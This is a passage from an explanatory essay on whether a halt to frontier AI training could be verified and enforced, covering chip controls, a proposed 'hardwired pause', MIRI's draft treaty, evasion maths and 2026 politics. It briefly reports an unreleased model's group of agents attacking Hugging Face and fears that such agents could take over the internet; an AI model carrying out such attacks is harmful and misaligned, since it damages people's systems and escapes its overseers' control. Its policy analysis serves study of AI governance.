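*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates that the steady background risk to humanity adds only about 0.003% a year, far too little to justify hurrying. But it also considers dangers from other new technologies, which together might be as large as the risk from AI. If those dangers are growing and superintelligence could prevent them, building it sooner might lower the total risk. On Carlsmith's estimates, if AI tools helped terrorists make new diseases and raised other existential risks from 0.1% to 1% a year, delay would have to bring roughly ten times the benefit to be worthwhile. But the same danger might also be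 a reason to pause before those tools spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies limiting who can have powerful AI create risks of their own. These policies, which they call nonproliferation, include licences to build models, export controls on chips and bans on releasing models that anyone can download. If only a few companies have powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in all those products. Computer worms spread this way in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Restrictions also leave society exposed if someone leaks a model, and keep outside researchers from studying the most advanced systems.

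Some researchers favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. For example, controls on dangerous biological materials would help stop an attacker whether or not AI had supplied the instructions. They think resilience is a better policy under uncertainty because it helps against many dangers, including those nobody has predicted.

Resilience is a good response to disasters that people can recover from, which excludes extinction, but it could still prevent a smaller disaster from growing into a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction also applies only partly to a halt. If every developer stopped training more capable models, other people could still use, copy and study existing ones. The problem of concentrated power would come mainly from enforcing the halt and deciding when to end it.

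They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further observations settled the question. The AI Futures Project objects to giving speculative risks a lower priority. Before those observations, a 2% risk of impact was as good a reason to prepare as any other 2% risk. And if research could show whether misalignment is a real danger, that would be a reason to do the research before taking an irreversible step.

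### Measures for either future

Some measures would help whether superintelligence is a serious danger or AI turns out to be a normal technology, but others would help in one case and do harm in the other.

| Measure | If superintelligence is a serious danger | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Give early signs that people are losing control | Help companies and governments fix ordinary failures |
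| Stronger defences against cyberattacks and pathogens | Limit what a rogue AI could do | Protect people from human attackers |
| More AI expertise in government | Helps officials recognise the danger | Helps them write better rules |
| Releasing powerful models for anyone to use | Makes a dangerous system harder to contain | Spreads power and helps defenders |
| Halting the training of more capable models | Buys time for safety research | Delays benefits and may concentrate power |

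Narayanan and Kapoor call measures like those in the first three rows "no regret" policies, and hope that people with very different views of AI can support them. They also favour cautiously spreading powerful models, but concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore want governments to be ready to change course.

In their joint statement in Asterisk, Kapoor and Narayanan also agree with the *AI 2027* forecasters on independent audits, on governments being able to track AI development, and on preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring. Some of these measures would make a later halt easier to carry out without committing anyone to one, so people who disagree about the risk can support the same preparations.

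They would still need to agree on what evidence should change the policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans, such as the point when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. By a similar measure, Anthropic was about halfway to that point in August 2026.

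## Could a halt be verified and enforced?

Preparing for a halt makes sense only if governments could carry one out. Carlsmith lists feasibility as one of the hard questions about restraint, and he is fairly pessimistic even about domestic rules. Rival countries would have to agree to a halt, which is a political problem. They would also need the technical means to detect and stop anyone secretly training a more capable model.

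### Why proposals target chips

Anyone can copy AI software onto a disk, but it is hard to hide the chips that train a leading model. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explains in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a developer might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train such a model but only a few to run it. During training, every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can begin, so tens of thousands of chips must work as one machine, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* describes. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took OpenAI four to six months and more than 100,000 chips, at a Texas site larger than Central Park.

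Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the mirrors in those machines come from a single German firm, Zeiss. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China can build the second-best kind of lithography machine but still needs foreign parts. A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply of new chips, though they would still have to deal with the chips companies already own.

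### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train leading models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Three of the researchers, the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised the proposal in a newspaper article, published in English in Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026).

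To train a model, a computer runs it on some data, measures its errors, and works out how each of the model's internal numbers, called weights, contributed to them. It then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Inference needs only the first step, running the model. Holliday says an inference-only chip restricts the operations needed for training, so that even many of these chips together couldn't efficiently train a successor to GPT-6. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards.

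One way to do this is to build the model into the chip. Taalas, a Toronto startup, etches the weights of a small Meta model permanently into the transistors of its HC1 chip. The newsletter article *Hardwired* gives the company's figure of about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times the speed of an Nvidia H200. The HC1 can't run any other model, let alone train one. It has some rewritable memory for adapters, small additions that fine-tune a model, so etching the weights doesn't prevent every change to the model's behavior. The chip holds only 8 billion weights, so at the same density a model with a trillion would need about 125 chips.

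The chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy Taalas, but analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* doubt that many businesses want a chip they must replace whenever they change models. A pause would weaken that objection, because leading models would go out of date more slowly.

Existing training chips would be the weak point for the first few years. Governments would have to find and register nearly all of them. Fithian expects this to be manageable because the chips are expensive and their sales are well documented. A business that buys $10 million of computer equipment will normally report it to claim the tax savings. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody was using the registered chips for training, until enough inference-only chips existed to replace them. Some training chips could remain in internationally governed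 "scientific preserves" for declared research.

The researchers think such a pause could last ten years or more, mainly because cheating would have to happen on a large scale. Going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheater would have to convince the world that all of them were being used for something else, such as profitable inference. Building a secret supply chain would be even harder. But the estimate assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can check on the other. It also depends on an accurate count of existing chips and on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

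### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that restricts training directly. The treaty measures training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, they use.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
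- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

Regulators could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Within 120 days, countries would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would reach the legal limit in

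$$\frac{10^{24}}{16\times10^{15}} \approx 6.3\times10^{7}\text{ seconds} \approx 2\text{ years}$$

The limit is far below what leading companies now use. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in five months, more than 1,000 times the limit. People could keep using today's models but couldn't train new ones nearly as large. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will let small training runs produce more capable models.

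Inspectors would need several ways to check what the monitored chips were doing, such as installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, or rerunning a declared job to see whether the result matched. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing inference. If inspectors still weren't satisfied, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does comparable work at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But it has had decades to develop its methods, and Fithian says the tools for checking AI chips are unfinished.

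The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, help people train it across scattered sites or produce better AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but think it is necessary here because developers could otherwise keep improving AI without larger training runs. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

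| | Hardwired pause | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Factories stop making training chips | Factories continue under monitoring |
| Existing training chips | Owners register them and gradually retire them | Owners keep them in monitored facilities |
| Legal uses | Inference on approved models, and some declared research | Inference, and training below the limits |
| Better training methods | Shorten the time the pause can last | Research into them is illegal |
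| Intended length | Ten years or more | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |

The hardwired pause offers better protection against a country that openly abandons the agreement. Under MIRI's draft, that country would still have its training chips and could start using them at once. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and estimate that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries gave up their existing chips and the factories that make them, but they prefer to keep the chips for their benefits. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, defines breakout time as the delay between breaking an agreement and succeeding. Its model is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which limited the country's ability to make material for a bomb quickly. That deal later collapsed, though the post attributes this to political pressures and not to the design.

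### How fast could an evader catch up?

Every halt based on chips has to contend with better training methods. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, training a model as good as the best one at the start of the halt takes only 2^(−*t*/*h*) of the original computing power. An evader with 1/*k* of that power can therefore match the frozen frontier after

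$$t = h\log_2 k$$

months. If *k* is 1,000, this is about 80 months when *h* is 8 and 40 months when *h* is 4.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of *h*, 8 months, with a range of about 2 to 22. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, lists it with two other figures, which imply 6 and 7½ months, though one is only a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used METR's time horizons, which also reflect improvements made after pretraining. It found that the computing power needed falls about 3.5-fold a year, which gives an *h* of 6.6 months, but part of that calculation relies on only two families of models.

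Progress may be much faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that the yearly fall could be tenfold or more, which would make *h* 3.6 months or less. But according to the paper, changing some doubtful assumptions could alter certain estimates nearly tenfold. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, suggests an even higher figure in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. At that rate, *h* is about 2 months, and an evader with a thousandth of the frontier's computing power would catch up in about 20 months.

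Scher's figure applies to followers, who can copy methods that others have already discovered. It is relevant to someone evading a halt because they, too, would be trying to reach a level that others have reached. But if the leaders stopped making discoveries, followers would eventually have none left to copy. One reader of Scher's post thought that estimates based on the falling cost of reaching a given test score exaggerate the improvement in algorithms.

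The same formula gives the largest cluster that governments could miss without anyone passing the frontier during the halt. For a halt of *T* months, *k* must be at least 2^(*T*/*h*). The table assumes that the frontier model was trained on 100,000 chips and that an evader trains for the same length of time on equally good chips.

| Length of halt | *h* = 12 months | *h* = 8 months | *h* = 4 months |
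|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25,000 chips | 12,500 chips | 1,600 chips |
| 5 years | 3,100 chips | 550 chips | 3 chips |
| 10 years | 100 chips | 3 chips | Less than one chip |

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says the American government could already order its own companies to stop improving their models, including those they use only internally, with essentially no preparation. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A two-year halt therefore looks enforceable unless methods improve very quickly. But if better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every 8 months, which is the usual estimate, a ten-year halt would require finding clusters of more than three chips, which isn't realistic.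 The hardwired pause could last that long only if methods improved much more slowly during it than they do now.

### Would a halt slow the improvement in methods?

There is some reason to expect that a halt to larger training runs would also slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured improvement between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that save more computing power as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. These changes would have saved much less if companies had not kept building larger models.

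Most of the other innovations the researchers tested saved about the same proportion of computing power at every scale. Together they made training less than ten times as efficient, according to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the MIT group behind the study. If an evader could count only on gains like these, at tenfold a decade, making up a thousandfold shortage of computing power would take thirty years. This estimate is probably too reassuring, since the study covers only pretraining and relies on extrapolation from experiments to much larger models. Whether algorithms would have improved more slowly without the boom in data centres is a separate and harder question, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Researchers also use large computers to test new ideas, so a halt might slow discoveries as well as reduce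 the benefit of each one.

Existing AI models could counteract this, because both plans leave them running and they can look for better training methods. In their November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues argued that existing AIs didn't obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much through inference alone. That is harder to argue now that AI does about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Without large training runs, automated researchers would have trouble testing their ideas at full scale, but they could still run small experiments. A halt that stopped only training might therefore leave *h* at 8 months or reduce it.

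Advances can also be sudden, which an average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed about 7.2-fold. With an *h* of 8 months, another advance of that size would bring every evader about 23 months closer to the frontier. An approach that needed hardly any computing power could make the limits useless, possibly with little warning. MIRI's proposed ban on research addresses this danger, but governments would have to enforce it against people who may need only an idea and a few chips.

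### Hidden data centres and stockpiles

An evader could avoid building a large data centre by training one model across many small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have pretrained models of up to 10 billion weights using hardware on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a model of 72 billion weights this way. These methods also weaken the slow-cable check, which works only if training needs fast connections.

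But scattering the chips doesn't reduce the number an evader needs. To match Astra's training with today's methods, someone would need more than 6,000 sites of 16 chips each, and a project that size would be very hard to keep secret. A thousandth of that computing power would fit in seven sites and cost about $3 million at 2025 prices. The danger from scattered training is therefore small at first but becomes serious once better methods make small clusters powerful. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the 16-chip limit or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he thinks a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

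Smuggling is a more immediate problem. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of a technology company with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At Scher and colleagues' price, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s. If the charge is true, the paper trail exposed the scheme only after enough hardware for a very large training run had been diverted. Governments might also stockpile chips before a halt began, or refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres. Monitoring new production wouldn't solve this, because the danger depends on how many chips are untracked, even if they are a small share of the world's total.

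Some researchers hope that mechanisms built into chips could help enforce a halt. A chip might need a regularly renewed licence to work, or disable itself if its location couldn't be verified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace existing chips. Scher and colleagues expect that it would take two to five years to develop security that could withstand a determined government, although weaker versions could be ready in months. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), the mechanisms for enforcing rules on a chip are still mostly policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build. For now, verification would depend on inspectors visiting the chips or making sure that they were switched off.

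### Capability without a large training run

A halt on training wouldn't stop AI from becoming more capable. Developers can improve a finished model with reinforcement learning or let it work longer on each answer. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time companies began doing more of both. MIRI's draft partly addresses this with a stricter limit on further training of existing models. That limit is hard to enforce for models that anyone can download, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications.

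Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference that the hardwired pause relies on, because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which is inference. Someone might run the attempts on inference-only chips and update the model on a small hidden stock of training chips. This would work only if the inference-only chips were approved to run the model the evader wanted to improve. Etching the weights into those chips would make evasion much harder, because they couldn't load the updated model.

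Longer thinking at inference is harder to restrict, because both plans are meant to preserve inference. Barnett answers that a dangerous amount of it might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Distinguishing dangerous inference from ordinary use would still be harder than detecting training, because inspectors would need to know something about what the model was working on.

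Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, wants to halt AI development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because once such a model exists, its owner can't prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and training makes many copies. Governments would then have to monitor even small clusters that could run the model. If the weights were public, stopping their use might be impossible.

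The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* gives two reasons to doubt that any halt could hold: nobody can verify how capable a country's best AI is, and nobody can make people forget what they know. It cites a June 2026 case in which the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it said that rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that had worried officials. This is a good objection to controlling abilities that have already spread, but a weaker one to limiting the next generation of models, since inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without knowing how capable a model is. However, those measurements become a poorer guide to capability as methods improve, and governments can't know in advance how fast that will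 happen.

Barnett thinks governments could reverse a failure of chip monitoring, but would find it difficult to recover untracked chips and almost impossible to undo better algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model. He wants governments to start tracking existing chips now, require location checks in new ones and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would keep a later halt possible without stopping AI development. He advises against waiting for a clear warning, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many.

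## Would governments and companies agree to a halt and keep to it?

Reliable inspectors are of little use unless governments and companies want a halt. Two rival countries might each prefer that both stop, but keep going because each fears being the only one to stop.

### The incentive to race

Suppose only two countries, A and B, could build superintelligence, and each must either halt or race. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, whoever builds it. Each country values winning safely at 10, a joint halt at 6, a safe win by its rival at 2, and extinction at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. These values are invented. With *p* at 20%, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

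| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 6, 6 | 1.6, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1.6 | 4.8, 4.8 |

If B halts, A gets 8 by racing and only 6 by halting. If B races, A gets 4.8 by racing and only 1.6 by halting. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 4.8 each, when they would have got 6 each if both had halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

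The result changes if both countries think that winning would probably be fatal too. Racing against a rival that has halted pays only when

$$10(1-p) > 6$$

which means when *p* is below 40%. Above that, neither country wants to break a halt that the other is keeping. They may still fear stopping alone, though. With *p* at 60%, a country whose rival races anyway gets 2.4 by racing and 0.8 by halting, so a race can continue simply because each side expects it to. A country should then halt only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will too. With *p* at 90%, a 7% chance is enough.

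Detection also weakens the incentive to cheat. Suppose there is a chance *d* that the honest country notices in time to restart its own programme, which turns the halt back into a race. Cheating is then worth

$$(1-d)\times 10(1-p) + d\times 6(1-p)$$

and a country gains nothing by cheating once this falls to 6.

| Chance that superintelligence kills everyone (*p*) | Value of racing alone | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
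|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 9 | 83% |
| 20% | 8 | 63% |
| 30% | 7 | 36% |
| 40% or more | 6 or less | None |

The more dangerous both governments think superintelligence is, the less reliable inspections have to be for a halt to hold. So an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's, even if wrong, would make a halt more feasible if both governments believed it. Belief by only one isn't enough. If government A puts the probability of catastrophe, *p*, at 60% and government B puts it at 10%, B will race unless it expects A to catch it, and A will race because B does.

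Companies face much the same problem, plus a legal one. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* says it is unclear whether antitrust enforcers would let AI companies slow down together.

### Three years of appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if developers wouldn't. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who had founded an AI company, xAI, that month. No leading company agreed to pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

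The institute's next appeal, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. It gathered more than 100,000 signatures, but no government adopted it. A ban on superintelligence is harder to apply than a ban on large training runs, because nobody can tell in advance which run would produce a superintelligence.

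In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, according to Quartz (2026). It cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said that all the leading developers would have to take part and be able to prove that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic's statement was a genuine call to slow down.

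On 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's head, Amodei, published a much more urgent appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically and that a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

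He also explained why a pause had made little sense to him in 2023. Models at the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little about alignment by studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable view of when extra time is most useful, but it gives governments little time to agree to a halt. They would have to do so once models are capable enough to be worth studying, when the models are already becoming dangerous and the companies that make them are rich.

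### What the companies promised

Amodei proposed three steps for pacing AI development, which he wrote "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

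Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) quotes him agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier", but he gave no figure or date for a slowdown. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which was carried out by an unreleased model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the direction of the essay. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he wants an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

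Anthropic has since gone further than it promised. By early December it had taken three steps:

- It had given six METR researchers access similar to that of employees since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.
- It had adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to improve the next one.
- It had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

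Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that Amodei presents these voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. They are also small. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that AI can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says the evaluators at the leading companies haven't received the full access they were promised, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

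Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and shouldn't be trusted to set its speed. Anthropic would indeed benefit if everyone slowed down and kept their places, but it would lose its lead if it slowed down alone, which may be why the voluntary steps are so modest. Investors didn't seem to mind them. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading in November, rose about 8% on the morning after it announced the delay. That is weak evidence of how investors would react to a real halt, which would last far longer than six weeks.

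In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He might welcome a halt that China verifiably joined if he thinks a halt is only infeasible, but better inspections wouldn't change his mind if he thinks it is undesirable even then. The blogger thezvi wants him to say which he believes.

### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump answered the September appeal within a day. He accepted that AI might need some guardrails but said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, not rein it in. He had just ordered officials to call all AI "super intelligence",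 and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* observes that he seemed unaware of the word's specific meaning.

A week later he said the race would have a winner and a loser and probably no second place, as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports. A leader who believes this has a strong reason to race. If a safe win is worth 20 rather than 10 in the example above, racing against a rival that has halted is the better choice as long as the chance of extinction is below 70%.

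China's foreign ministry first warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). It objected partly to Amodei's terms, which included continued American restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called his essay a Cold War playbook. Amodei feared that America would stop alone while China sped up, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026).

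A halt that preserves an American lead may be worth much less to China than to America. Suppose China values it at 4 instead of 6. If China thinks it has an even chance of winning, it will prefer an open race unless it puts the risk of extinction above a third. It would accept the halt more readily if it expected to lose.

The ministry sounded more conciliatory the next day. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesman calling for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and for the United Nations to lead on global rules. China had also just issued a new version of its national framework for AI safety. But UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026) reports that neither China nor the United States joined other world leaders who proposed controls on AI that month.

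Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither government agreed to slow AI development. Reports of serious incidents through the channel might later bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together.

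On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, among them Amodei, Musk and Jensen Huang, signed a one-page accord. It calls for companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* says the accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it morally binding.

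### Bills in Congress

Of the bills described here, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September, would impose a halt. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and says the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill would also require the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent other countries from building superintelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That partly addresses the fear of stopping alone, but the American pause wouldn't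 wait for those agreements.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a milder law. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work, and regulators could block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI replied that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which studies AI law, liked many of the proposals but pointed out that the one federal bill Anthropic had supported was far weaker than what Amodei proposed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes both Yoon and Bullock.

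As of early December 2026, neither country had enacted or promised a halt. Democrats won the November elections and will control the new Congress, which makes some kind of AI law more likely, but Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Earlier attempts at restraint

Governments and scientists have held back from dangerous technologies before. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections and American promises to defend allies helped. But the treaty has failed several times, most clearly when North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

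Under the 1987 missile agreement that Anthropic cited, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Missiles are easy to count and have no commercial use. Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither's survival depended on the other's compliance. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

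The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without a system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992. Countries later negotiated a draft inspection agreement, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its companies' secrets. AI companies have the same worry about embedded evaluators. The convention still helped to make germ warfare disreputable, and most countries seem to have obeyed it.

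The pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, is the best example of scientists halting their own work. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. The pause ended about seven months later, when scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety rules for resuming. Few laboratories could do the work, and the first company built on it, Genentech, didn't exist until 1976. The scientists could also end the pause in a practical way, by matching the containment of each experiment to its apparent risk, whereas nobody has an equivalent set of rules for superintelligence.

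Restraint over human cloning has lasted much longer. Dozens of countries banned it after Dolly the sheep's birth was announced in 1997, although the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. No one has produced a confirmed human clone. But few people want a clone, and cloning gives a country no power over its rivals. Even so, a single researcher can break a consensus of this kind. In 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China, against the advice of most scientists in his field. Other countries learned of it only when the news came out.

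AI is worth far more money than any of these technologies were when people restrained them. Karpf notes that Anthropic has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A halt would also require governments to give up a possible military advantage, as the missile treaty did, but would leave them no comparable weapon in reserve.

The evidence on detection is more mixed. A very large training run is easier to find than a germ laboratory. But inspectors can count missiles from outside and know what they are, whereas a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Better training methods would also make evasion easier every year, a problem the missile inspectors didn't have. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an AI slowdown could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.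 An AI halt does have one advantage over missile treaties, because if both governments came to think that superintelligence would kill its owner too, neither would want to be the first to build it.

### "A halt is impossible" is also a forecast

Amodei's word "infeasible" is a prediction about what governments will do over several years, under pressures nobody has faced before. So is Tyler Cowen's claim that America's enemies wouldn't slow down even if America did. Both predictions may be right, and incentives and precedents give them some support, but societies' responses to AI have been especially hard to foresee. In August 2026 few people would have predicted the reaction to Coxon's resignation, or that the heads of three rival companies would endorse a slower pace within the same week. Kennedy's forecast that restraint on nuclear weapons would fail was well informed but much too pessimistic.

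Someone who dismisses forecasts of catastrophe because nobody can foresee the effects of AI can't consistently be sure that a halt is impossible. They can argue from evidence that a halt is unlikely, but then they have to let pessimists argue from evidence about catastrophe. Short-term predictions about either one are safer. It was easy to predict in early December that Congress wouldn't ban superintelligence before Christmas, but that is little help in judging what Congress would do after an AI had killed thousands of people.

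Pessimists have to be consistent as well. Suppose someone thinks extinction is 95% likely without a halt and 20% likely with one. If they are sure there will be no halt, their p(doom) is 95%. If they give a halt a 40% chance, it is

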